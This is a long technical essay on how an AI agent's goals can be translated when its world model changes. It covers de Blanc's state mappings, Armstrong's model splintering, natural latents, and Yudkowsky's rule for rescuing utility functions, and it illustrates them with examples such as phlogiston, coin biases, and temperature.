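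The loss is harmless here because the agent does not care which of the middle cells it is in. A more gradual goal also survives. If the old cells had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. This partly answers a critic's objection that composing U with a map produces a staircase. If each of ten old positions turns out to be ten new ones and φ rounds down, the agent would be indifferent among the ten new positions in each group, although it had always preferred to be further along. Maps that spread probability over several old positions can smooth out the steps. The critic also suggested choosing the smoothest or simplest utility function whose average over each group of ten equals the old score. That seems sensible, but it adds a preference for smoothness to the old goal.

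De Blanc mentioned another possible answer, though he thought it stretched plausibility. Since the corridor is longer than expected, perhaps the agent should stand one step short of the right end. To add a lamp to his example, suppose another agent had wanted to stand under one three steps from the left wall. This answer would be correct for that agent. In the old model, the spot under the lamp was the right end, so this agent's utilities were also 0, 0, 0 and 1. The method therefore cannot distinguish the two agents and sends both to cell 5. It could not match cell 4 with the old right end, because an agent in cell 4 does not see the end of the corridor, and the divergence would be infinite. Translating the goal thus requires a choice between cells, which the method makes according to which cells look alike.

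### Matching states by structure

A translation that depends only on structure resembles Lewis's account of reference, in which an old term names whatever comes close enough to playing the role that the old theory gave its referent. It works fairly well on the earlier examples, which de Blanc did not discuss. Momentum has the amounts and visible effects that impetus was supposed to have, so φ would match the two and the gunner could keep ranking his shots. The translation would also help the chemist who wanted phlogiston out of the room. Candles burn brightly in air with little phlogiston according to her old theory, and in air with plenty of oxygen according to her new one. A structural map should match these states, which would lead her to let oxygen in, whereas the purely causal account would have led her to take it out.

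But a gunner who valued the inner push for its own sake would get the same translation, and would go on maximising something he no longer believes is a push.

The structure of the two models can also fail to determine a unique φ. Suppose an agent lives in a house with two rooms that look identical, and a single action takes it from either room to the other. It wants to be in the room above its owner's bedroom. If its new model also has two such rooms, φ can match each room to its original or swap them, and the total divergence is zero either way. The agent might remember which room it started in, but de Blanc's total does not include memories. Swapping the rooms changes where the agent spends its time, whereas swapping the two square roots of −1 made no difference to an engineer's ranking.

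### Signals that stay the same

De Blanc considered only models with the same sensor and motor symbols, treating these as fixed parts of the agent's body. The comparison between the old and new models depends on this, because the symbols are all that the two are certain to share. Philosophers of science have long disputed whether observers with different theories share anything of the kind. N. R. Hanson wrote in 1958 that seeing is a "theory-laden" undertaking, and Kuhn wrote that what people see depends partly on what earlier experience has taught them to see. *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011) quotes both and criticizes the claim as still vague.

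Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, defended the possibility of theory-neutral observation. His opponents held that there is no sharp line between perception and thought, and inferred that there is none between observation and theory. Fodor proposed a different psychology in which, as Churchland (1988) describes it, peripheral "modules" insulated from a person's beliefs resolve most of the ambiguity in what the senses take in. Such modules would give people something like de Blanc's fixed sensor symbols. But Churchland argued that Fodor's claims about human psychology were mostly irrelevant to the dispute about knowledge.

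A machine is in a better position than an astronomer here, because de Blanc's sensor symbols need not mean anything to the agent, just as the needle positions on Feyerabend's voltmeter mean nothing without a theory. Renaming "right end" as "signal 3" would not change the corridor result. Two models can both predict signal 3 and differ completely on what it represents.

The objection is stronger when someone's theory has already shaped the agent's inputs, as is usual with scientific data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (Boyd and Bogen, revised 2026) notes that when scientists use models to make and interpret observations, some of the content of their results comes from human concepts. Suppose a telescope's software labels each light "planet" or "star" before passing it to the agent. If an engineer updates the software to follow Copernicus, the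 sun's label changes from "planet" to "star", and the agent has to match the old signals to the new ones before it can match any states. De Blanc left the replacement of sensors and motors as an open problem.

### Room for "no counterpart"

Each column of φ sums to one, so every state of the new model is treated as a mixture of old states and gets a utility. De Blanc's method therefore has no way to mark a goal as no longer applicable. A goal could still stop distinguishing between outcomes if all the new utilities happened to be equal, but hill climbing leaves small stray weights, such as the 0.001 and 0.014 in the corridor's ψ. If stray weights in φ made one flask of gas count as 0.001 of a flask of pure phlogiston, a chemist who wanted only phlogiston would devote herself to collecting that gas.

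A natural repair, which is not de Blanc's, is to add one more row to φ for "no counterpart". Suppose a sick woman could have a machine replace her with ten healthy copies. Her old model contains only her death, worth 0, and her ordinary survival, worth 1. Suppose φ gives the ten copies a weight of 0.1 on death, 0.2 on survival and 0.7 on "no counterpart". If u is the utility of "no counterpart", the machine is worth

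0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.7u = 0.2 + 0.7u.

Her alternative is an operation that gives her a 40% chance of ordinary survival, so it is worth 0.4. If u is 0, the machine is worth 0.2 and she should have the operation. If u is 0.5, the machine is worth 0.55 and she should use it. The two are equally good when u is 2/7, or about 0.29. Nothing in her old utility function determines u, and no experiment could measure it, so she sets u by deciding how much she values something new. She could also leave u open and not rank the two options, as with the bodies that differ in rest mass and relativistic mass.

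She would still have to make the decision if she went back to a map without the extra row. If she divided the 0.7 between death and survival in the same proportion as the rest, the machine would be worth 2/3. Setting u to 2/3 gives the same result, so the original rule implicitly sets a value for u.

The extra row also complicates the search for φ. Someone has to specify what a state with no counterpart predicts and how much to penalise a map for using the row. If the penalty is too small, the search will classify familiar things as having no counterpart, and if it is too large, the row will stay empty.

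### How bad a match has to be

Another way to let the method fail is to set a limit on how poor the best map may be. Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, offer a definition of this kind for concepts in different languages. They represent a concept as a cloud of points, one for each recorded use of a word, positioned by a language model. A good map τ from one cloud to another should take the centre of the first to within a distance ε of the centre of the second. It should also preserve which uses are near which, with an average error in rank below δ. Two concepts are *unalignable* at these tolerances if no map achieves both, that is, if

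inf_τ max{centre error / ε, rank error / δ} > 1,

where "inf" stands for the lowest value that any map can reach.

One of their examples is a word whose meaning changed within a single language. The Mandarin word *qíng* now means feeling or affection, but in classical texts it centred on the facts of a situation. A modern reader following an old instruction to establish the *qíng* of a dispute would ask about feelings instead of facts.

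Taken literally, the definition may never apply, because sliding the whole first cloud until its centre coincides with that of the second keeps every point's neighbours the same and makes both errors zero. The definition can apply only if each point must land on a point of the second cloud. Hsieh and Lian illustrate it with examples but do no calculations for them, and they accept that two language models may yield different sets of unalignable concepts.

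Separate tolerances also work well for de Blanc's maps, where the sliding trick is impossible because φ must put its weights on actual old states. One could call two models unalignable if no pair of maps keeps the sensor terms of the total below ε and the transition terms below δ. For de Blanc's best corridor maps, the sensor terms come to about 0.02 and the transition terms to about 6.9. (These figures are calculated here from his rounded matrices, with natural logarithms.) An agent with a δ of 5 would reject the maps, although they put the goal in exactly the right place. All the error in the transition terms comes from steps into or out of the middle cells, which do not matter to this agent.

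A poor overall fit does not show that a goal has lapsed. A large model could also fit well almost everywhere but badly at the one state the agent wants to reach. Limiting the error in the utilities would be better, but nobody can measure that error without already knowing the right translation. The theory of natural latents is instead an attempt to guarantee in advance, under certain conditions, that two models share a concept.

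### When one feature becomes several

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong starts from a map that covers only part of the new model. In his formalism, a model consists of a set of features, such as pressure or colour, the environments in which the model is valid, and probabilities that connect the features. A new model refines an old one if it predicts at least as well and a map q takes some of its environments onto all the old ones. For example, the ideal gas law uses the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. A more accurate law adds the volume that the molecules themselves take up, and q simply ignores the addition. A new reward function R\* is faithful to the old one, R, if

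R\*(e) = R(q(e))

for every new environment e to which q applies. In other environments R\* can take any value, so there are usually many faithful versions of R. *Model splintering* occurs when the features on which someone built a goal come apart, so that several natural versions disagree. Armstrong calls the task of extending the goal past that point *concept extrapolation*.

Suppose a factory handles only red cubes and blue eggs. The cubes are smooth and dark, while the eggs are furry and glow. A sorting machine earns a point for every red object. Inside the factory it could equally well count cubes, smooth objects or dark objects, or use any weighted mixture whose weights add up to one, including

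R\* = cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red.

This correctly gives 1 for each red cube and 0 for each blue egg. But it gives −1 for a furry, glowing red egg, where a count of red objects would give 1, and it gives 2 for a smooth, dark blue cube.

Armstrong therefore considers only natural versions, meaning roughly simple ones. This excludes a rule that counts every red object except one particular cube, but it also relies on someone's sense of what is simple. In the interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he and Filan discussed a harder case. Filan wants a high bank balance. The record of Bitcoin transactions grows longer every day, so one could extend this wish as "high until the record reaches a certain length, and low after that". Armstrong replied that such a reversal should show in some way in what Filan says or does, and that without such evidence one should ignore the possibility.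 He conceded that people use their own judgement to decide which changes are relevant.

A concept in the old model may have one natural heir in the new model, several, or none. Armstrong thinks energy passed from Newton's physics to special relativity with a definite continuity. Temperature has at least two heirs. One is the physicists' quantity, defined by how a body's energy changes with its entropy, and another is how hot or cold things feel. A metal bench and a wooden one at 5°C have the same temperature in the first sense, but the metal feels colder, so a caretaker who has to keep the benches equally warm must know which sense is meant. Armstrong thinks the "air" and "fire" of ancient Greek physics have no real heir, although the prediction that a stone will sink in a pond survived. Filan objected that people still use both words and mostly agree about what is air. Both seem right. A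 goal about breathing air carries over because the everyday use of the word survived, but a goal about restoring fire to its natural place does not, because it depends on the theory of elements, which did not survive.

The same difficulty arises on a small scale in software that learns from examples. In one test, pictures of a 0 above another 0 are labelled "zero", and pictures of a 1 above another 1 are labelled "one". People see two features that could explain the labels, the upper digit and the lower one, but a program could use hundreds, such as the upper left curve of either 0. Armstrong's group found that unlabelled pictures help to narrow these down. Given many pictures of a 0 above a 1, the program can detect that the upper and lower digits can differ, and it can produce a candidate rule for each. The pictures do not show which rule the labeller had in mind.

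Agents trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game, had a failure similar to the one in de Blanc's corridor. During training, the coin they were supposed to collect was always at the far right. When researchers moved it, the agents ignored it and went to the far right.

An agent should also look for such splits between its newest model and the model in which it received the goal, not just between successive models. Suppose the sorting machine at first detects only colour. When it leaves the factory, it extends its rule to all red objects, which is the only natural option. When it later learns to detect shape, it continues to count red objects, which again seems natural. Neither step reveals the split, but if the machine compares its latest model directly with the original factory, it finds that "red" and "cube" fitted its instructions equally well.

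### Acting cautiously or asking

Once an agent has found several versions of its goal, it can favour actions that do reasonably well on all of them. A cautious diamond-making machine, for example, would make the 90-atom diamond from carbon-12 rather than the 100-atom one from carbon-14, giving up at most 10 points to avoid the risk of scoring nothing.

Armstrong suggests, as one possibility, adding the logarithms of an option's scores on different versions of a goal. If option X scores 9 and 1 on two versions and option Y scores 4 and 4, plain addition favours X by 10 to 8. Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the scores, so it favours Y by 16 to 9. Changing the units of either score does not affect the ranking, which is convenient when the versions have no common scale. However, an agent that uses this rule has to decide where zero is on each scale, and that choice can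 change the ranking. If 10 is added to every score, the products become 209 for X and 196 for Y, so X wins.

Filan pointed out that no mixture helps if one version of a goal is the reverse of another, as with the bank balance, because the two agree on nothing. Armstrong accepted this and called the cautious mixture a placeholder. He expects most real conflicts to be milder. For example, people who have never decided how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth would give many different answers, but hardly any of those answers would lead to a world without art or a world without people.

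The agent can also ask its designers. Their time is limited, so it makes sense to ask when a goal splinters and the versions recommend different actions. An agent can prepare for this by not settling on one version too early. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games. The agent's designers give it a list of actions but not their effects. It works out what kinds of objects each game contains, and it keeps a list of candidate goals and unresolved hypotheses about them alongside a program that calculates the reward. Such an agent has less need to translate an old utility function, because it is still working out what the goal is.

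This works if the person who gave the instruction already had a preference to find out. The person who told the sorting machine to count red objects probably knew whether colour or shape mattered and had no reason to mention it. But people's own concepts can also split. If Homer had told a machine to increase people's honour, he would presumably have thought the instruction clear. Honour has since divided into reputation, integrity, chastity and the readiness to take revenge, among other things, and a machine can increase some of these only by reducing others. Homer could have said which he preferred if asked, but he might not have had a preference before then.

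## When a concept is guaranteed to carry over

Homer could not have known that honour would later divide into several things. If an agent could tell in advance which of its concepts will remain intact in later models, it could state its goals in terms of those concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for a test that would identify them. Their test mostly concerns the agent's present model, whereas De Blanc's map compares two models the agent already has. They suggest scientists could use the test to check whether current concepts are likely to carry over into paradigms nobody has thought of yet.

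The test applies to a *latent variable*, a variable in a model that an agent infers instead of observing. Whether a thing is latent depends on the agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of Neptune, which was latent for most scientists but observable for Johann Galle through his telescope. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, people's values take latent variables in their world models as inputs, not the complete low-level state of the universe. For instance, we can't observe a friend's pain directly, so we infer it from her face and voice.

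### Two conditions

*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* describes a sample of sunflowers and tulips. The sunflowers are yellow and more than 1.5 metres tall, and the tulips are red and less than 1 metre tall, so you can guess a plant's height fairly well from its colour. The latent variable is the species. Once you know the species, knowing the colour doesn't help you guess the height any better. You can also work out the species from either the colour or the height alone.

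Wentworth and Lorell turn these two facts into conditions on a latent variable Λ and two observations, X₁ and X₂:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the observations are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Each observation is enough to determine Λ: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A *natural latent* satisfies both. With more than two observations, redundancy also has a weaker form, which requires only that one can recover Λ when any one observation is left out. The weak and strong forms are the same when there are only two observations.

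The main theorem assumes that two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to the observations X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob, satisfies mediation in that agent's own model. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂. If Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, anyone who knows the value of Λᴮ can work out Λᴬ, which is what the household robot needed f to do.

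To see why naturalness is enough, suppose Alice can read her latent off either observation. The two observations then always give the same value for it. Bob's latent accounts for everything the observations have in common, so it must also account for this agreement, which it can do only by fixing the value of Alice's latent. This half of the proof requires only that Bob's latent satisfy mediation and Alice's satisfy redundancy.

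Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's guarantee covers this case only if her latent is a function of X₁. By the same argument, her latent must also be a function of X₂. Together, these two conditions make up redundancy.

Real observations rarely meet the conditions exactly. Suppose Alice sees a random digit, 0 or 1, and Bob sees a copy of it, except that 1% of the time a fresh random digit replaces the copy. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) points out that the copy still carries 0.955 bits of information about the original, but nothing remains that both of them can work out with certainty. Wentworth and Lorell therefore also prove an approximate version. Let H(Λ | X) be the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after someone has seen X, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about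 a fair coin toss. Then

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med measures how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that either observation leaves.

### A coin with a hidden bias

The following example is not from the paper. A bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin that look alike. One kind lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. Alice draws a coin and flips it in two batches of 100. Her latent is the coin's bias, 0.2 or 0.8, and the batches are independent given the bias.

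Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. A typical batch from that coin, with 80 heads and 20 tails, gives odds of 4⁶⁰ to 1. If Alice guesses 0.8 whenever a batch has more than 50 heads, and 0.2 otherwise, she will guess wrong in about one of every 75 billion batches. So either batch almost certainly reveals the bias, and ε_red is less than a billionth of a bit.

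Now suppose that Bob explains the flips by some other variable, M, which also makes the batches independent. For a given value of M, let q be the probability that the first batch has more than 50 heads and r the probability that the second does. The batches then point to different biases with probability

q(1 − r) + r(1 − q).

If q and r were both ½, this would happen half the time. But it almost never happens, so for nearly every value of M that occurs, q and r must both be close to 0 or both close to 1. Anyone who knows M therefore knows which way the batches lean, and so knows the bias. Bob may think of M as the mood of a spirit in the coin, but his model still contains Alice's variable.

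The guarantee fails when each batch is a single flip. One head makes Alice only 80% confident that she has a 0.8 coin, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The bound on H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) is then 1.44 bits, more than the one bit of uncertainty she started with. Bob's kinds can now be quite different from hers. Suppose he believes that 18% of the coins always land heads, 18% always land tails and 64% are fair. Like Alice, he expects two heads 34% of the time, two tails 34% of the time and one of each 32% of the time. In both models the flips are independent given the kind of coin. But Alice's 0.8 coins make up half the bag, and no combination of Bob's kinds adds up to half. If she wanted to collect 0.8 coins, nothing in his model would correspond to her goal.

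Like Kuhn's rival taxonomies, these rival sorts of coin fit the same data, but neither translates into the other. More flips would decide between them, because a fair coin would give about 50 heads in 100, and such a result has almost no probability under Alice's model.

The bias in this example has only two values, which makes it easy to recover. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and which Carol flips in two batches of 1,000. The batches usually agree on whether heads or tails is more common, and disagree mainly when the coin is nearly fair. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which is more common in the other, so any variable that makes the batches independent leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which is more common in either batch.

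An agent could rely on the concept "leans towards heads" to carry over, but not on "has a bias of exactly 0.618". *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) shows for a die that a second run as long as the first adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long both runs are, because doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate.

A reader of *Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural Latent* gave an everyday example. The temperature of a bathroom affects both whether the mirror fogs up and whether you get goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, you can tell from either one which side of that point the room is on, but not the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that a coarser variable of this kind exists whenever a latent approximately meets a looser version of the two conditions, but withdrew it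 after readers found a flaw. Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, used AI models to find a new proof, which was verified with the proof checker Lean. The new proof initially bounded the coarser variable's total error at 1,771 times the original's, and other contributors soon lowered that factor to below 7.

### Whether this answers Kuhn

Kuhn held that a Copernican cannot simply add Ptolemy's planets to his taxonomy. Suppose X₁ is a body's path across the sky during one year and X₂ is its path during another. Either path alone shows whether the body wanders among the fixed stars. Any model that fully explains what the two paths have in common must therefore determine which bodies wander. Copernicus's model does, because an astronomer can use its orbits to calculate where each body will appear from the earth.

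This is compatible with Kuhn's no-overlap principle, since a function of the new theory's variables need not be one of its kinds. An agent usually needs only the function to keep an old goal. But for the traveller who wanted to visit every planet, the guarantee covers only one of his three restatements, the wandering lights, and he still has to decide whether that was what he wanted.

A more serious difficulty is that the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, while new theories are attractive largely because they make different ones. The paper partly addresses this by allowing the agents to disagree about observations other than X₁ and X₂. One can choose X₁ and X₂ from the old theory's domain, such as two weighings of a brick, and ignore the orbit of Mercury. But even there, Newton's and Einstein's predictions agree exactly only in the limit of low speeds. The bound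 above allows for errors in mediation and redundancy but not in the agreement itself, as its authors acknowledge in the online discussion of *Natural Latents*.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows how badly this can fail. Somebody sends a million random bits down a cable. Alice is almost certain that the cable works and the output equals the input. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and outputs unrelated bits. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, less than one in a quadrillion. Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty because the input and output are unrelated in his model. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart in Kullback–Leibler divergence, but their latents differ by a million bits.

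Fifty bits is small next to a million, but Alice and Bob give opposite answers about whether the output will match the input, so they hardly agree in the way that Newton and Einstein agree about bricks. A reader also doubted that robustness was desirable here, because one clever experiment can decide between two theories of how the brain works, and researchers ought to change their concepts when it does.

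For concepts that sort things into a few classes, a simpler argument (not one from these sources) covers approximate agreement. Suppose Bob's latent M makes the observations independent. Given a value of M, let qᵢ be the probability in his model that the first observation indicates class i, and rᵢ the probability that the second does. Then

P(both indicate the same class | M) = Σᵢ qᵢrᵢ ≤ maxᵢ qᵢ.

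The last term is the chance of being right when one uses M to guess the most likely class. So the probability that Bob can identify the class indicated by the first observation is at least the probability that the two observations agree. This result does not depend on Alice's probabilities. If her theory implies that the observations disagree with probability η, and his raises that probability by at most δ, he will guess wrongly with probability at most η + δ. δ is almost 1 for the cable, but it would be negligible for two weighings of a brick, sorted into "heavier than a kilogram" and "lighter", unless the brick weighed very close to a kilogram.

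This seems a good reply to Kuhn where the theories share observations, but Kuhn doubted that they always do. If an Aristotelian records "a weight falling with difficulty" and Galileo records "a pendulum", they have no common X₁ to assign probabilities to. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide their observations into parts. Kuhn's later position helps here, because he thought that rival theories share most of their vocabulary. The Aristotelian and Galileo could both record where the weight was at each beat of the pulse. Anyone who thinks, as Feyerabend did, that some competing theories share no element of meaning will deny that those theories have even this much in common, and so will not think the theorem applies to them.

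A single latent is not enough to represent one of Kuhn's clusters of interdependent terms. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* covers models with many latents, each attached to the set of observations it helps to explain. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) shows that the exact agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. When two models meet Eisenstat's conditions perfectly, each latent in one is a function of its counterpart in the other and every latent that helps to explain all of the counterpart's observations and others too. A translator may therefore need several new terms to recover one old term, roughly as Kuhn would have expected.

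An agent that is undecided between theories can also test a concept against all of them at once. *A Robust Natural Latent Over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural* proves that if a latent stays approximately natural for a weighted mixture of models whatever the weights, it is approximately natural for each model separately. The agent must already have the rival models, so it cannot use this test for a theory that nobody has proposed.

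### Temperature and phlogiston

Wentworth and Lorell give the temperature of a gas as an example of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, any sizeable portion has the same temperature as the rest, and given that temperature, the detailed states of well-separated portions are approximately independent. Extending the example to the change from classical thermodynamics to the kinetic theory is this report's step, not theirs.

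Suppose Alice accepts the classical theory and wants her bath at 40°C, to the nearest degree. After she stirs the water, thermometers at the two ends will nearly always show the same temperature. Bob accepts the kinetic theory and explains this by the average energy of the molecules. Her temperature is a function of his average energy, so her goal carries over. Feyerabend points out that nothing in the kinetic theory exactly fits the classical definition of temperature, but this doesn't affect her goal, because redundancy requires only that the readings agree.

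The size of the portion matters for the same reason as the number of coin flips. According to the kinetic theory, someone who knew the energies of only 100 atoms of helium at room temperature would typically misjudge the temperature by about 24 degrees. With 10²⁰ atoms, about the number in four cubic centimetres of the gas at ordinary pressure, the error would be about 25 billionths of a degree. A goal about the temperature of a bath is therefore much safer than one about the temperature of a hundred atoms. The guarantee also doesn't hold until Alice stirs the water, because one end may be hot and the other cold.

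Phlogiston gives a more mixed result. Suppose a chemist puts a lighted candle in one sample of air and a mouse in another sample from the same vessel. If the candle burns well and the mouse thrives, she can conclude from either test alone that the air contains little phlogiston. Lavoisier's theory has to explain why the tests agree, and it does so by the proportion of oxygen in the air. Her division of airs into good and bad therefore carries over, and so does her goal of keeping the air in her laboratory good.

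This depends on which airs she has tested. In pure nitrous oxide a candle burns but a mouse suffocates, so if much of her stock were that gas, the two tests would often disagree and she would lose the guarantee. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* makes a similar point about the flowers. If someone painted every tulip blue, a model that defined tulips as short red plants would have to change.

None of this guarantees that the chemist's wish for a flask of pure phlogiston carries over, because no pair of observations ever showed that a flask contained any. She also believed that the same substance makes air bad and metals shiny. Shine and conductivity might each be enough to pick out the metals among her samples, and then the class of metals would carry over too. But the guarantees for bad air and for metals would be separate, and neither requires the new theory to contain a single thing responsible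 for both.

### States the old model never represented

Many goals concern latents that ordinary observations do not determine, such as pain. A reader raised this in the discussion of the paper as a remaining obstacle to recovering what people care about from an AI system's latents. A patient who wakes during surgery, still paralysed by a drug, may be in agony that neither her face nor her voice reveals. Doctors who trained a machine on faces and voices could be confident that any later model would preserve the concept "looks and sounds as if she is in pain", but that concept would not detect this patient's pain.

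Even a perfect translation of a concept fixes the old goal only for the values that the concept used to take. Suppose that Alice's utility function gives 1 to owning an 0.8 coin and 0 to owning an 0.2 coin. The theorem assures her that she can find both kinds in Bob's model. Bob's physics then shows her how to make a coin with any bias b she likes, and she has enough metal for one. She can make a coin with a bias of 0.95 or one with a bias of 0.7. Each of these three rules agrees with her old utilities:

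| Rule | Bias 0.95 | Bias 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if heads is likelier than tails, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises steadily with the bias: (b − 0.2)/0.6 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Falls with distance from 0.8: 1 − \|b − 0.8\|/0.6 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

She is indifferent under the first rule, should make the 0.95 coin under the second, and should make the 0.7 coin under the third. More flips would not help her choose, because she already knows the bias of each coin she could make. Carrying her goal over still requires a choice, even though the concept in it carries over exactly.

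Such cases can matter even when they are very rare. If only one coin in a trillion had a bias other than 0.2 or 0.8, Alice's latent would still be natural to a very good approximation, but that approximation is an average over the coins she expects to draw from the bag. Once she can make coins herself, she will make an unusual one if her rule gives it the highest score.

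## Whether a goal with no counterpart should be rebuilt or given up

Alice has to decide which biases to value, but her coins exist. Phlogiston does not, so the chemist who wanted a flask of pure phlogiston cannot have one, and no map between her old theory and her new one will help. She could look for something to want in its place, or she could give up the goal and spend her time on other things.

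### Things with parts and things that do not exist

A new theory's basic vocabulary can lack a concept either because the thing it refers to consists of something more basic or because no such thing exists. In modern physics, heat is an example of the first, since it consists of the motion of molecules, and phlogiston is an example of the second. One reader of Wei Dai's 2012 post about the household robot drew this distinction and thought that discovering something doesn't exist was far harder to deal with.

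The reader relied on the Great Reductionist Thesis from *Mixed Reference*, which holds, roughly, that every meaningful statement about the world comes down to a combination of physical facts and logic. "There are three coins in the jar", for example, combines facts about some pieces of metal with the logic of the number three. If the thesis is true and everything an agent values is real, some formula in the new physics expresses the agent's goal, even if nobody has found it. If something the agent values isn't real, no such formula exists. The reader added that people who stop believing in God face this harder problem and manage to deal with it.

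People sometimes confuse the two kinds of discovery. Another participant joked about a murderer who argues that everything is empty of existence, so his victims never existed and he can't have killed them. He is told to make that argument to his prison walls, which by his reasoning don't exist either.

Dai doubted that even the easier problem had a solution. To define in terms of particles when there is an apple on the table, we have to decide whether an apple carved from marble or an apple in a virtual-reality game counts. Usually it doesn't matter what we call these, but it does matter for a word like "pain" if it appears in a utility function. He was right that the boundary is hard to draw, but an ordinary apple counts wherever we draw it, whereas no substance is a clear case of phlogiston.

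It can also be unclear which kind of discovery someone has made. For example, it is unclear whether impetus turned out to be momentum or turned out not to exist.

### Yudkowsky's rule for warmth

In *Rescuing the utility function*, an article on the mathematics and AI safety website Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a rule for things that turn out to have parts. He imagines that humans valued warmth for its own sake. They would want the world to be warm and not just to feel warm, much as you want your friends to be happy and would not settle for falsely believing that they are. Physicists then prove that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles.

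People who learn that hot things are made of fast-moving particles might react with horror. Picturing the particles gives them no feeling of warmth, however fast the particles move, so they conclude that heat doesn't exist and that their sensation of it was an illusion. But they could equally well conclude that valuable things can have parts, just as a sock still exists when we learn that it is only threads woven together. On this second view, the moving particles are the heat in the bathwater, and a warm summer is still better than a cold winter.

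Yudkowsky's rule is that when X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X, though other considerations may later change this. He named the rule after "saving the phenomena", the principle that a new theory of astronomy must still predict that the sun rises in the morning.

He offers the rule as a recommendation about what to value, and points out that the horrified reaction contains one too. The physicists showed only that heat isn't basic, although "There is no such thing as heat" sounds like a result in physics. Concluding that the universe has lost something requires a further premise, that only basic things can be valuable. Nobody had much reason to expect the lowest level of physics to match the way human brains represent the world, so anyone who held that premise was almost bound to end up valuing nothing.

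To see what could justify the rule, Yudkowsky compares three agents:

- The first is confused. It is drawn to warmth, troubled by the particles, and aware that its attitudes do not fit together.
- The second has erased all its feelings about warmth and does not want them back.
- The third feels about disordered kinetic energy as the first feels about warmth.

The second and third agents are both consistent, and neither has any reason of its own to become like the other. Yudkowsky concedes that the first agent therefore can't choose between them just by wanting to be consistent. In the notation used for the robot, the second agent's utility function assigns zero to every state, and the third agent's scores each state by its heat. The usual axioms of rational choice allow both. An agent that values nothing is unusually easy to keep consistent, since it never prefers one thing to another.

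Yudkowsky appeals instead to the first agent's own unsorted intuitions. He suggests that becoming indifferent to everything does not seem very sensible. This would not persuade the second agent, any more than an argument for valuing paperclips would persuade most people. But the first agent is the one who needs advice, and it is hard to see what better argument anyone could give it.

Human beings also can't delete their feelings at will. Someone who decides that warmth is worthless will still enjoy it and may eventually "snap out of it". One commenter on Dai's post described being depressed for two weeks after concluding that the universe had no meaning. The commenter then decided it was enough that their own atoms happened to form something that cares about things, and ended up happier than before. But when Dai asked whether people can count on everything adding up to "moral normality",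 another commenter said no, because people do sometimes lose their minds over nihilism.

### Where the rule stops

In symbols, with U for the old utility function and V for the new one, the default is

if X consists of Y, then V(Y) = U(X).

Phlogiston does not consist of anything, so the rule gives the chemist no instruction. The rule's success with heat therefore cannot by itself justify a replacement for phlogiston, though this is not a defect in the rule.

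The rule is not enough on its own even for some things that do exist. Yudkowsky imagines people who valued the heat of fireplaces and the heat of chilli peppers as a single thing, "warmth". A fire raises the temperature of the tongue, while a chilli triggers some of the same nerves without heating it. By default both would keep their value, but people who learned this might reasonably decide that only fires had ever mattered to them, so carrying the goal over involves a choice about what it covers.

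Yudkowsky illustrates a missing counterpart with caloric, the fluid that heat was once thought to be. Suppose people liked warmth, came to believe that heat was a fluid, and then built a moral theory in which the fluid made warmth good. When physicists abandon caloric, these people could value whatever most resembles it, perhaps electricity, or give up on warmth altogether. Yudkowsky prefers that they go back to the liking for warmth that came before the theory and attach it to kinetic energy. He calls this "rewind and rescue".

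The chemist who wanted the phlogiston out of her room can do the same, because she wanted candles to burn and people to breathe before she knew any chemistry. But rewinding fails for someone who had no earlier wish to go back to, such as a collector who first read about phlogiston in a book and wanted a flask of it simply because it would be phlogiston.

Sometimes an agent can't rewind because the mistake was there from the start. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines aliens born with a sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and that whatever she commands is right. If they discover that she doesn't know everything, they have no earlier attitude to return to. They might accept commands from a queen who merely knows a great deal, or try to build one who knows as much as possible. He thinks they would more likely ask the Queen what to do.

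Yudkowsky also suggests that a good resolution should look like what you would have taken for granted if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had suggested that you panic about it. A child who always knew that heat is kinetic energy would still grow up liking warm summers, so this test supports keeping the goal about warmth. Yudkowsky does not apply the test to phlogiston, but it would support dropping the collector's goal, because a child brought up on Lavoisier's chemistry would never think of wanting a flask of phlogiston.

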